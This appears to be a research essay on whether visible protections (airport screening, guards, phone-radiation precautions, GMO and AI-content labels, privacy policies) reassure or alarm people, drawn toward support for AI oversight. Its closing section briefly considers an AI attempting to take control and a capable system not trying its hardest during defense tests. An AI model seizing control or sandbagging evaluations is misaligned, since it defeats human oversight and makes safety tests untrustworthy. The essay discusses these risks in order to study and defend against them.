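Blalock and colleagues studied whether people bought tickets, which may be better evidence than what they tell pollsters. Airports adopted the two big changes on different dates, so the researchers could compare airports that had just made a change with airports that had not. For example, New York's Kennedy airport started screening checked bags in late October 2002, but Atlanta's airport didn't start until around New Year. If fewer people flew from Kennedy in the last quarter of 2002 and Atlanta had no such drop, baggage screening was a likely cause.

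Because something else might have gone wrong at Kennedy at the same time, the researchers also counted passengers who were only changing planes there. These passengers took the same flights but didn't go through security at Kennedy, so most other problems at the airport would have deterred them too.

Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their trip at an airport by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. The number of connecting passengers did not fall. On trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the drop was about 16 percent. The switch from private to federal passenger screeners made no measurable difference, with an estimated drop of 0.4 percent and a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

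The inconvenience of baggage screening led some travelers to drive instead of fly, the opposite of what reassurance is supposed to do for frightened people. Blalock and colleagues estimate very roughly that 129 people died on the roads in the last three months of 2002 as a result.

These results show only the net effect of screening, which can attract nervous passengers and drive away impatient ones. Baggage screening clearly drove away more passengers than it attracted, but nobody knows how many it attracted. The researchers had no measurements of the delay, but they calculate that an extra half hour would reduce demand by about 6 percent, which would explain the whole drop without any gain from reassurance. If travelers were more sensitive to cost than that calculation assumes, the same delay would reduce demand by 7.6 percent, and reassurance might have made up the difference. A delay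 of only 15 minutes would explain only about half of the drop, and something else about the screening must have put people off.

The study could also have missed reassurance that spread across the whole country at once. Someone in Atlanta who saw the new screeners on television might have felt better about flying before any arrived at the airport there, and a comparison between airports can't detect that. The data end in 2003, too soon to show whether passengers came back once they were used to the screening.

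### Support for restrictive policies

The closest equivalent here to demand for AI oversight is support for tough counterterrorism policies, which fell as airport security grew. In January 2002, 47 percent of Americans told Gallup that the government should take all steps to prevent terrorism even if that violated civil liberties. By September the figure was 33 percent, and no later poll on Gallup's page shows a higher one. This decline is roughly what someone worried about symbolic hardening would predict.

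But worry about terrorism was 35 percent in February 2002 and 38 percent in September, so the decline did not come from reduced fear. If the new security caused the decline, it probably did so by persuading people that the government had done enough. In political scientists' thermostatic model of this kind of reaction, the public wants less new policy as it sees more adopted. The shock may also have been wearing off, or arguments about surveillance and detention may have made people think harder about their liberties.

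The question also mixes two things, because a person can want more security without wanting to give up rights. In July 2005, 78 percent of Americans favored airport-style security on trains, subways and buses, but only 6 percent would let police enter homes without a warrant. In the same poll, 57 percent said airplanes had the right amount of security and 35 percent said they did not have enough. For mass transit, 39 percent said the amount was right and 53 percent said it was not enough. Perhaps people were satisfied with airport screening but not with the lightly guarded subway. However, terrorists had bombed London's trains and a bus two weeks earlier, which was reason enough to want more security on mass transit.

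Attention to terrorism fell more clearly than fear of it, which suggests that an issue can become less prominent in politics while people remain just as worried about it. Mueller and Stewart report that the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem had not risen above 20 percent since 2002. They attribute this to competition from the wars in the Middle East and later the economy, not to better security.

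Across individuals, fear of terrorism is correlated with policy support. Leonie Huddy and colleagues surveyed Americans in the months after the attacks and found that people who saw a greater threat of terrorism were more supportive of surveillance at home and military action abroad. People who felt anxious, as distinct from judging the threat to be high, were less supportive of military action. A security measure that calms people might therefore affect their policy views differently from one that convinces them the danger is small. But these comparisons can't show that calming someone would change that person's views, because people who see more danger may also differ in other ways that explain theirs.

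### The end of the shoe rule

In July 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced that passengers could keep their shoes on at checkpoints, AARP reported. The change ended a visible security measure that had lasted about 20 years, and Noem said it would make screening more efficient. If taking off their shoes had reassured passengers, they should have felt less safe after the rule ended.

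Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether travelers felt any less safe after they could keep their shoes on at screening in July 2025. The closest evidence is an October 2025 poll, described in Ipsos' *Americans are worried about the U.S. falling behind* and commissioned by the U.S. Travel Association, an industry group that campaigns for faster screening. Hospitality Net's *Americans Dissatisfied with Travel Security Experience* reports that 80 percent supported keeping shoes on, and Prevue Meetings' *Poll* reports that 91 percent felt safe when traveling. Travelers weren't alarmed, but the poll can't show whether their feelings had changed, because there is no matching figure from before July.

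The shoes-off rule may also have been less theatrical than it looked. WTOP's *TSA's "shoes-on" policy faces pushback from prominent Senate Democrat* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found in a classified audit that TSA scanners cannot effectively screen shoes. Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA restore the rule at once. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the department disputes the inspector general's claims. If the inspector general is right, one of the most ridiculed measures at the airport compensated for a real weakness in the scanners, and the people who welcomed its end in October 2025 had no way of knowing that.

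### Why the case can't settle the question

It is hard to tell how airport security affected public fear, because there is no otherwise identical country that had the same attacks but left its airports unchanged. New measures also tended to coincide with frightening news. Gallup found that 53 percent of Americans were not afraid at all to fly in March 2006, compared with 40 percent after the liquids plot in August. By then, passengers were giving up their drinks at checkpoints, which might have calmed them or reminded them of the plot, and the poll can't separate either effect from that of the plot itself. If bad news added 10 points to public worry and visible security took away 10, the polls would show no change.

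Public fear may also have led to heavier security. Mueller and Stewart argue that officials were mostly responding to public fear, not creating it, and Mueller (2023) makes the same case in *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state*. If they are right, we would expect high fear and heavy security together even if the security was quite reassuring. Studies of guards, barriers and armed police can avoid this problem when the researchers control who sees the protection.

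Even a clear answer about airports would apply only partly to AI. The new screening came after the attacks, when nearly everyone already knew about the danger and fear was high enough to fall substantially. Many people have thought much less about the worst harms from AI, so visible security measures are more likely to alarm them than airport screening was to alarm the public.

Airport security took travelers' time and privacy, which gave them a reason to want less of it however afraid they were. Rules on AI development would fall mainly on a few companies, so a voter who becomes slightly less worried about AI gains little by dropping support for them, except perhaps cheaper or earlier products. This suggests that some reassurance would weaken support for AI oversight less than it weakened support for counterterrorism policy. But AI companies have the money and the motive to tell the public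 that existing protections are enough, while no industry stood to gain in the same way from persuading Americans that terrorism was under control.

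## Whether visible protections make people feel safer

Polls about airport security can't separate the effect of the screening from the effect of the frightening news that came with it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by randomly choosing who hears about a protection, or by following the same people as protections go up around them. None of the studies below concerns AI. Some found that protections calmed people, and others found the opposite.

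### Why the same guard can calm or frighten

A traveler who sees armed police at a station may feel safer because somebody is dealing with a danger (the reassurance effect), or less safe because their presence suggests there is a danger (the alarm effect). Both can occur in one person, in which case a survey shows only the net effect.

Which effect is larger should depend on how likely the person already thought an attack was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traveler puts the chance of an attack on the station this year at 1 percent. When she sees the police, she decides they must know of a threat and raises the chance of an attempt to 3 percent. She also thinks the police would stop half of all attempts, so her perceived risk rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Another traveler had already put the chance at 10 percent. Because he already thought an attack was fairly likely, seeing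 the police raises his estimate of an attempt only to 11 percent. He also thinks they would stop half of all attempts, so his perceived risk falls from 10 percent to 5.5 percent.

On this reasoning, a visible protection should reassure people more than it alarms them if they already fear the danger and believe the protection works. It should do the opposite if they first learn of the danger from the protection or doubt that it does much.

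### Guards, barriers and armed police

*Evaluating the Societal Response to Antiterrorism Measures* (Grosskopf, 2006) found that largely the same security measures can reassure people or unsettle them, depending on whether the threat is crime or terrorism. In two University of Florida studies, people looked at pictures of the inside and outside of buildings. When the subject was ordinary crime, they felt three to six times less vulnerable to theft, battery and sexual assault in places with visible security. Few found heavily guarded places unfriendly (6 percent) or uncomfortable (13 percent). But people reacted to many of the same measures with suspicion, tension and fear when the subject was terrorism. Grosskopf suggests that people understand terrorism less well than crime and find it harder to predict.

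The terrorism result is weak evidence because it came from a pilot study of students. The study also used pictures, and people may feel differently about a barrier they walk past every morning.

*Security interventions and perceived safety and threat following workplace terrorism* (2020) is about the security measures Norwegian ministries added after a terrorist set off a car bomb in Oslo's government district on July 22, 2011, killing eight people and wounding more than 200. The researchers surveyed ministry employees 10, 22 and 34 months after the attack, with 1,493 participants in the first survey and 1,009 in the last. Meanwhile, the ministries installed roadblocks, guarded entrances, high-security doors and bulletproof glass, though some installed many more than others. The government's security organization scored each ministry from 1 to 3 for each period, and the researchers added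 the scores together over time because the measures accumulated.

Employees said how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel safe when I am at work." In one version of the analysis, each extra point of visible security was associated with 14 percent higher odds of feeling safer (an odds ratio of 1.14). In a ministry where half the staff felt very safe, one more point would correspond to an increase to about 53 percent. By the third survey, two ministries could differ by as much as six points. If the effect were real and the same for each point, that would correspond to a difference between 50 percent and about 69 percent.

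But the evidence for any effect is weak. If security made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers also adjusted for evacuation training, which meant leaving out ministries with no records of it, the figure rose to about 6 percent. They didn't plan the analysis in detail before seeing the data, so they can't rule out that their choices affected the result.

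The results are also hard to interpret because a ministry's security score could only go up over time, and people's feelings also change as time passes after an attack. Before the researchers adjusted for time, higher security scores were linked to feeling much safer, but also to more agreement that another attack on the workplace was "only a matter of time." After the adjustment, the link with feeling safer was weaker and the link with expecting another attack was gone.

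People can evidently feel safer without thinking an attack has become less likely. On a five-point scale, average felt safety rose from 4.08 in the first survey to 4.33 in the last, while the expectation of another attack also rose slightly, from 1.68 to 1.80. This matters for the argument about AI because someone who feels personally protected but still expects a disaster has good reason to keep wanting oversight.

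According to the Norwegian paper, scholars more often argue that visible security frightens people, but they tend to assume this rather than test it. The paper cites a Danish study that found that visible security reassured people in public places. It also cites several studies of American schools in which students with more visible security around them felt less safe. Most of those studies surveyed students only once, and schools with more violence probably install more metal detectors, so the violence may explain the fear.

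*Fear of crime on the rail networks* asked 154 British rail passengers and 81 railway police officers which measures against terrorism reassured them. Armed police reassured 80.8 percent and police dogs 81 percent, but awareness campaigns reassured only 36.5 percent. The police figures somewhat overstate how reassured passengers were, because officers made up a third of the sample and were more easily reassured. People who thought a measure deterred terrorists also tended to find it reassuring.

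The written comments were less favorable. One respondent wrote, "if I see armed police officers it makes me think there's an increased risk." Another suggested that people would feel safer if a campaign explained that the officers were a routine precaution, not a response to a threat. The same person may therefore describe armed police as reassuring in a questionnaire and still be frightened to see six of them on a platform without explanation. Prospect's *Posters, police and the public* (2017), an overview of British counterterrorism measures, also describes mixed reactions and concludes that patrols and security checks generally make people feel safer, particularly if the authorities explain what has changed and why.

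During the rail study, attackers murdered a soldier in Woolwich, London. People surveyed afterwards found the same security measures slightly less reassuring than people surveyed before, with an average score of 17.8 compared with 19.1. The difference is borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that bad news can weaken reassurance even when the protection hasn't changed and the attack happened somewhere else.

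### News that counterterrorism works

Three experiments on Americans suggest that policymakers can reduce the fear of terrorism, at least in the short run. In *When the “Laws of Fear” Do Not Apply*, Shelby and Hoffman (2017) gave some participants information about effective counterterrorism. These participants had more confidence in the government's ability to protect citizens and were less concerned about future attacks than those who didn't get it. By contrast, the Cato Institute paper on fear after 2001 holds that policymakers can do "little, if anything" to reduce the fear of terrorism.

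The experiments in *People feel safer when they see effective counterterrorism polices in action* (Hoffman, 2018) used quite different materials. One was a news story, written by the researchers, about preventing attacks on a university campus. Another was the Israeli military's announcement that it had killed a senior member of Hamas's military wing. In the last experiment, a third of the participants watched a CNN report about an attack on a bus in Israel, a third watched the same report followed by a video of Israeli counterterrorism training, and a third watched nothing. All of them then said how willing they would be to travel to Israel.

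Those who saw only the bus attack were the least willing. Those who also saw the training video were about as willing as those who had seen nothing, so the reassuring video seems to have canceled the effect of the frightening one. But it didn't make people feel better than if they had seen neither. Nobody watched only the training video, so the experiment can't show how it would affect people who weren't already thinking about bombs, the people it would be most likely to alarm.

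Shelby and Hoffman think that people feel insecure when they can't control their exposure to a danger, and that a competent government can supply that control. In support of this, they found that information about ineffective counterterrorism did not reassure people. This slightly eases the worry about security theater, because people may not be calmed by a measure they know is weak. But participants had only the researchers' materials to judge by. A training video shows soldiers who look capable, and viewers can't check whether the exercise would stop a real attack.

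### Precautions against mobile phone radiation

Some AI risks are more like radiation from mobile phones and their transmitter masts than like terrorism, a danger that everyone has heard of and nobody doubts. The danger from this radiation is technical and may not exist at the levels people encounter. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence of harm, but many governments recommend precautions anyway, often hoping to calm public concern.

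Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether describing precautions makes people feel safer. They gave 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck in Austria a short text about the debate over mobile phone radiation, which said that an international commission considered existing exposure limits adequate. Some people, chosen at random, also read one sentence about a precaution: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some areas. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale.

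All three versions raised the average feeling of threat, although the result for the advice to minimize exposure was less certain than the other two. Wiedemann and Schütz also told half of the participants that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this made no measurable difference. Perhaps people pay more attention to what authorities do than to what scientists say, though the statement may have been too mild.

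A smaller experiment with 84 people tested a different precaution, which was to involve residents in decisions about where to put masts. This precaution had no clear effect on how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that public health was well protected. That result does not fit the idea that precautions reassure people by increasing trust.

The experiments don't quite test how people react to being protected. Austrians who read about stricter limits in Switzerland learned that their neighbors had a protection they lacked. Similarly, local demands to keep masts away from schools don't mean that anyone has moved one. Some of the added worry may have come from feeling less protected than other people, which wouldn't happen if people's own government announced a protection.

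Most later studies also found that precautions alarmed people. In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) surveyed 639 people at two Swiss universities and found that precautions again raised concern but not trust. Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, pooled the experiments that compared people who read precautionary recommendations with people who read the same text without them. The recommendations raised perceived risk by 0.14 standard deviations for phones and 0.18 for masts. The estimate for electromagnetic fields in general was 0.15, but this could be due to chance. Four of the nine phone comparisons come from one multi-country experiment, reported by Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) in *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*.

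These effects are small. With a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, a random person who had read the recommendations would be more worried than a random person who hadn't about 55 percent of the time. Böhmert found no increase in anxiety after people read the recommendations, and no increase in imagined symptoms when they sat near a fake wireless antenna. He concludes that the rise in perceived risk is too small to have further effects. That may go too far, because he also describes an experiment in which 54 percent of people who received precautionary advice changed how they used their phones within two weeks, compared with 35 percent of people who got a booklet without it.

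Small averages can also hide strong reactions in both directions. In a British survey about a government leaflet on mobile phones, which Böhmert summarizes, between 40 and 50 percent said a given precaution made them more concerned, while 20 to 30 percent said it made them less concerned. Fewer than a third recognized the leaflet's recommendations.

Explaining the precautions better didn't make people feel safer. When Böhmert told people that the advice was meant for those who were already concerned, their perceived risk stayed the same. When he explained why the precautions reduced exposure, the explanation made going without them seem riskier.

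### Labels on genetically engineered food

Vermont is the only American state to have put its own mandatory labels on genetically engineered food. Opponents of such labels had warned that shoppers would take them as a sign of danger. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) reported in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that the labels reduced opposition to the food by 19 percent.

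Kolodinsky and Lusk compared surveys in Vermont with surveys in the rest of the country, before and after the law took effect on July 1, 2016, using 7,871 responses in all. Vermonters said by phone whether they opposed genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the food supply, while other Americans said online whether they were worried about a health hazard in their food over the next two weeks. On a five-point scale, average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 points, from 3.85 to 3.62. Concern elsewhere rose by 0.04, so Vermont's relative fall was 0.28. Like the comparison between airports, this one removes influences common to both places. The questions could differ, provided that the answers would have moved together without the law.

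The 19 percent figure comes from a more complicated model, in which the fall is 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by Vermont's estimated level after labeling. Dividing by the level the model implies without labels, the usual way to express a fall, gives 16 percent. The simpler comparison gives only about 7 percent.

The individual surveys also raise doubts about the larger estimate. Opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014 and 3.78 a year later, then jumped to 4.01 in March 2016, fell to 3.47 that November, and rose to 3.72 in March 2017. It hardly changed over the three years, and neither did concern in the rest of the country. The larger estimate depends on assuming that opposition in Vermont would have kept rising without the labels. It is at least as plausible that something pushed opposition up in early 2016 and then wore off.

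A campaign might have done that. Kolodinsky and Lusk write that Vermont had no ballot initiative and therefore no campaigns to sway voters. But Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, interviewed leaders of the coalition behind the law, who described a series of major educational campaigns after it passed. In 2015, the state also asked for public comments on the details of the labels. However, Vermonters were no more likely to report seeing information about genetic engineering before the labels appeared than after, which supports Kolodinsky and Lusk.

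Adalja and colleagues compared breakfast cereal sales in Vermont with sales in counties in neighboring Maine that had previously followed a similar pattern. After Vermont's House of Representatives passed the GMO labeling bill in May 2013, the market share of cereals with a voluntary non-GMO label rose by about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the comparison counties. They detected no further change three years later, when the mandatory labels became law. The debate about the labels alarmed some shoppers, but the labels themselves did little to alarm or reassure them. The published version, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues), reaches the same conclusion.

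People can oppose GMOs less and still buy the same cereal, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Shoppers determined to avoid GMOs could already look for the voluntary label. Both comparisons are also weaker because several big food companies started labeling nationwide in the spring of 2016, so shoppers outside Vermont saw some of the labels too. The labels were inconspicuous, and the state law was in force for less than a month before a federal law overrode it.

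WAMC's *Study assesses consumer reaction to GMO labels* (2015) reports that Kolodinsky's earlier surveys of 2,012 Vermonters, conducted over several years before the labels reached the shelves, showed that the label alone had no impact on opposition to GMOs. Popular Science's *Labeling GMOs might not actually make them seem scarier* adds that Vermont is an unusual state, as shown by the fact that it passed the law. The Vermont results are fairly good evidence that the labels didn't scare people, but much weaker evidence that they reassured them.

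### What seems to decide the direction

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest an explanation. The table lists them and the main difference in what people knew beforehand.

| Study | Method | What people already knew | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosskopf, crime | Reactions to pictures | Familiar danger | Reassurance |
| Grosskopf, terrorism | Reactions to pictures | Known but poorly understood danger | Alarm |
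| Norwegian ministries | Three surveys over two years | A terrorist had bombed their workplace district | Weak evidence of reassurance |
| British railways | One survey | Well-known danger | Mostly reassurance |
| Shelby and Hoffman | Three experiments | Researchers had brought terrorism to mind | Reassurance |
| Mobile phone studies | Pooled experiments | Uncertain, technical danger | Slight alarm |
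| Vermont labels | Surveys before and after | Years of public debate | Disputed reassurance |

Familiarity with the danger fits these results best. People who knew the danger well mostly found protection reassuring, while precautions against a danger that many people had barely considered made them somewhat more worried. Grosskopf's study is the best single piece of evidence, because many of the measures were the same and only the danger changed, but it is also one of the weaker studies. The results from American schools don't fit well, because students already know about school violence without seeing a metal detector.

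The effect of prior fear is harder to separate from that of familiarity, and the evidence on it is mixed. The example of the two travelers suggests that precautions reassure people who are already afraid and worry those who are not. The Norwegian employees had good reason to be afraid, and protection seems to have helped them. In Böhmert's experiments, precautions raised perceived risk mainly among people who were not generally anxious, which also fits. But he describes British discussion groups in which the opposite happened. The people already concerned about phones were uneasy about the precautions, while some of those who had paid little attention found them reassuring. People who already distrust the authorities may take a precaution as an admission that there is a danger.

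Shelby and Hoffman's explanation is control. Kolodinsky and Lusk mention it as one possibility, along with trust, but their study couldn't show why opposition fell. A label lets shoppers avoid an ingredient, and an effective army can stop attackers. However, giving people something to do is evidently not enough. Advice to use a headset gives phone users direct control over their exposure, yet such advice raised their perceived risk. In Oslo, evacuation training had no detectable effect on how safe people felt or how much threat they perceived. People may be reassured by the belief that somebody competent has the danger under control, whether or not they can do anything about it themselves.

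Differences in the questions asked may also explain part of the apparent disagreement. Researchers who asked "do you feel safe here?" tended to find reassurance, while those who asked "how threatened do you feel by this technology?" tended to find alarm.

### What this predicts for AI

If familiarity is the main condition, reactions to AI protections should depend on how familiar the harm is. Many people know about phone scams, so a bank that announces better defenses against cloned voices will probably reassure its customers. Announcing defenses against AI-designed viruses, or an emergency switch for an AI that escapes human control, is more likely to alarm people who had never taken those threats seriously. The evidence from mobile phones suggests that the average change would be small, perhaps 4 points on a 100-point scale of worry with a standard deviation of 25. Public drills might have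 little effect either way, as in Oslo.

This is nearly the opposite of what the argument about symbolic hardening requires. That argument is most worrying for rare, extreme harms, where the public can't judge how well a protection works, but new protections against these harms are also the most likely to frighten people.

But the prediction could change quickly after a disaster involving AI, because everyone would then know of the danger and the public would be more like the Norwegian employees than the Austrian students. Visible protections might then calm people just when demand for oversight was highest. Something similar could happen without a disaster if years of news made the danger familiar. The Vermont sales data suggest that most of the alarm may come while people are arguing about a measure and fade by the time it is in place.

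All of this is quite uncertain, because it is easy to find a condition that fits seven results after seeing them, and none of these studies was designed to test familiarity. AI also differs from phone radiation in that people work with it and talk to it every day, so they may feel they know it well while knowing little about its worst risks. Scam defenses will probably reassure people, but the prediction of alarm about extreme risks is little better than a guess. Direct experiments on AI safeguards should count for more than any comparison with phone masts or cereal.

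## Whether people can tell weak protections from strong ones

A weak measure misleads only people who overestimate it. Someone who hears that social networks will label AI-made pictures, and correctly concludes that this will catch only careless fakes, has no reason to worry less about the rest. So the argument about symbolic hardening holds only if visible protections reassure people more than their actual strength justifies.

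People can overrate a protection in at least two ways. They may judge it by how visible it is instead of by what it stops, or they may assume a measure that covers part of a danger covers all of it. The evidence on the second mistake is better, and some of it is about AI.

### Searching everyone or searching a few

*Keep the status quo* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 624 adults in German-speaking Switzerland compared two imaginary airports. One searched every passenger but missed some illegal objects. The other searched a random sample of passengers more thoroughly and found every illegal object they carried. Both airports had the same overall chance of detecting an illegal object. For example, a quick search of everyone that finds half of all weapons catches as many as a thorough search of a random half of passengers that finds every weapon. About half of the participants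 read a sentence saying the chances were equal, and the others had to work it out from the numbers.

Only 40 percent accepted that the chances were equal, while 39 percent thought the airport that searched everyone would catch more and 21 percent thought the other one would. Even among those told outright that the chances were equal, only 48 percent accepted it, and people who said they were good with numbers did no better. On average, participants considered the airport that searched everyone more secure, fairer and better at deterring crime.

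Participants were wrong about detection, given the odds they had been told, but they may have been partly right about deterrence. When the researchers asked them to imagine smuggling something illegal, 59 percent chose the airport with random searches and only 15 percent chose the one that searched everyone. If real smugglers think the same way, searching everyone deters more of them even though it doesn't catch a larger share. But these were ordinary Swiss adults imagining a crime, and a professional smuggler would have more reason to find out the odds. Some participants may also have doubted, reasonably, that any search finds everything.

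The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which people judged full screening safer than random screening, whether the random sample was 30 percent of passengers or 90 percent. Preferring full screening was reasonable because nobody had told them the detection rates, but they should not have treated 30 percent and 90 percent alike. They seem to have considered whether the airport screened everyone and ignored the percentage.

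If people think about AI in the same way, a regulator that ran a quick test on every new model would look stricter than one that examined a random few in depth, even if both found the same number of dangerous models. The experiment also casts doubt on whether publishing test results would prevent such misjudgments, since most participants didn't accept the right answer even with it in front of them. People may misjudge climate policy in a similar way, since they have rated making green electricity the default option as about as effective as a carbon tax.

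### What people think a privacy policy promises

A website's privacy policy is a legal document that describes how the site collects, uses and shares personal data. It may well say that the site sells the data. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brings together six national surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. Each asked, in slightly different words, whether having a privacy policy means that a site keeps people's information from other companies. Across the surveys, 54 to 73 percent of respondents wrongly said that it does.

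These percentages leave out people who said they weren't sure. As a share of everyone surveyed, about 62 percent were wrong in 2009, 53 percent in 2012 and 58 percent in 2015. Some of those who were wrong were probably guessing. The figures may also be inflated because people tend to agree with survey statements, and agreeing was always the wrong answer here. Even so, the misunderstanding is clearly widespread. Turow told the Pew Research Center that it starts with what people assume a privacy policy is, and that many never read one.

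In both the 2009 and 2012 surveys, 62 percent of respondents who misread the term agreed that existing laws and practices protected consumers' privacy reasonably well. Among those who understood it, 44 percent agreed in 2009 and 40 percent in 2012. This difference is what we would expect if overrating a protection made people want fewer rules.

But this pattern could have other explanations. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would have agreed with both statements even if the two beliefs were unrelated. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already believes that the law protects privacy might reasonably conclude that a document called a privacy policy does too.

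Misunderstanding the term doesn't make people feel safe in general, either. Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports on a 2023 survey in which 56 percent of adults still didn't understand the term, while 80 percent believed that what companies know about them can cause them harm. At least 36 percent (56 + 80 − 100) must therefore overrate this one protection and still worry about harm.

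### Fact-checkers' warnings and the headlines without them

Putting warnings on some false headlines can make headlines without warnings seem slightly more accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. For one group, half of the false headlines carried a notice saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The notice lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this group also rated headlines without a notice, whether true or false, about 0.011 more accurate than people who saw no notices did.

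It can be reasonable to trust a headline more because it carries no warning. In a second experiment, 1,568 people saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and in one group 12 of the false ones were stamped "FALSE". That left 16 true and 4 false headlines unstamped, so an unstamped headline had an 80 percent chance of being true, compared with 50 percent for the whole set. On a real social network, fact-checkers might reach only one false story in a hundred. If half of all stories were false, an unmarked story would then have a 50.3 percent chance of being true (100 ÷ 199), so the missing warning would be almost no evidence of truth. People who overestimate how much has been checked will trust unmarked stories too much.

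In the second experiment, 38 percent of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. The group was also more willing to share unstamped false headlines (36 percent) than a group that saw no stamps at all (30 percent). When the researchers stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE" as well, only 16 percent thought the unstamped ones had been verified, and willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 27 percent. Showing people which headlines had passed a check worked much better than telling the Swiss participants the odds, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

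Warnings on only some false headlines can increase average belief in false headlines. By the first experiment's estimates, this happens when fact-checkers mark less than about a quarter of them (0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.032)). The threshold is probably lower where people know that most stories go unchecked, because they would be less likely to take a missing warning as evidence that a story is true.

### Labels on AI content

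Labels on AI content are the best test of this error for AI, because many people now see them and they will always miss some of that content. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, European Union rules requiring labels on certain AI-made content took effect on August 2, 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social networks apply European law, found that the networks label such content only partially.

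Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested partial labeling. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI. Two-thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. Everyone then said whether the event in each picture had really happened. A label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels on some pictures also made the unlabeled ones seem more authentic, by 0.019 on the same scale, or about 0.06 standard deviations.

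Even this small effect may be mostly harmless, because perceived authenticity rose more for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabeled AI pictures (0.011). The rise for the AI pictures could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two really differ. Most participants were also young, skilled internet users, so it provides little evidence about older people, who may be easier to fool.

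In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Some of the false claims came with AI pictures, and others with ordinary photographs. Labels raised the share of correct answers about the false claims with AI pictures from 82 to 85 percent. But they made people more likely to believe the false claims with ordinary photographs. The paper's statistical model implies that correct answers about those claims fell by about 3 percentage points, as much as they rose for the claims with AI pictures.

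The labels in this study told people how a picture was made, and people used them to decide whether a story was true. Even if platforms labeled every AI picture, a real photograph with a false caption would still have no label, which might make it seem more believable.

Labels can also fail to reduce the danger they are meant to address. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told some of them that AI had written it. The message persuaded those who were told about as much as those who saw no label. A law requiring labels on AI-written political messages might therefore reassure voters who worry about manipulation without making them harder to manipulate.

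### Distrust, critics and journalists

One objection is that people aren't so gullible. They discount a protection when they distrust whoever offers it, and polls suggest that many people distrust AI companies. Some studies also find that people are too suspicious. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI picture. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that their participants were generally more inclined to reject a claim than to accept it. Shelby and Hoffman's experiments on terrorism showed that people aren't reassured by a protection when they hear it is ineffective.

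Distrust is a safeguard, but people don't always act on it. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67 percent of those who saw only correct labels suspected that some AI pictures lacked one, though the question was leading and the true share may be lower. Their answers still followed the labels. Similarly, the privacy surveys found that many Americans fear what companies do with their data but misread the companies' policies. People may apply their distrust when they think about a company but forget it when they glance at a label. A company can also gain trust from others' reputations by hiring a respected auditor or announcing its promises at the White House.

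Distrust also does little to help people distinguish good protections from bad ones. Psychologists separate a person's general readiness to accept claims from sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. They calculate sensitivity as z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of true and false claims the person accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who accepts 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones scores about 0.47, which was the average among participants who saw no labels. Those who saw labels averaged 0.41, so the labels, if anything, slightly reduced sensitivity.

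Someone who dismisses every safeguard is never falsely reassured, but also can't recognize a good one and gives companies little reason to build one.

Critics and journalists can tell the public when a protection is weak, as they did when they reported how many fake weapons got past airport screeners. But such findings help only if people hear about them. Turow's first survey, in 2003, found that 57 percent of home internet users misunderstood what a privacy policy means. Later surveys found the same mistake, but Turow and colleagues noted in 2018 that the popular press had paid it little attention. In 2023, the figure was 56 percent on a somewhat different question.

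People seem most likely to expose a weak protection when its failure hurts someone who notices it. Meta used to label pictures "Made with AI", but hurriedly changed the label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly marked their own pictures. Photographers can see a false label on their work and have good reason to object, but people fooled by an unlabeled AI picture don't know that anything went wrong.

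### Defenses against a more capable AI

Protections are even harder to judge when the AI system is more capable than the people defending against it. The first full test would be an actual attempt by such a system to take control. Before that, engineers can test the defense only against weaker systems, or against a capable one that may not be trying its hardest. Failing these tests is much more informative than passing them, because a defense that can't stop a weaker system is unlikely to stop a stronger one.

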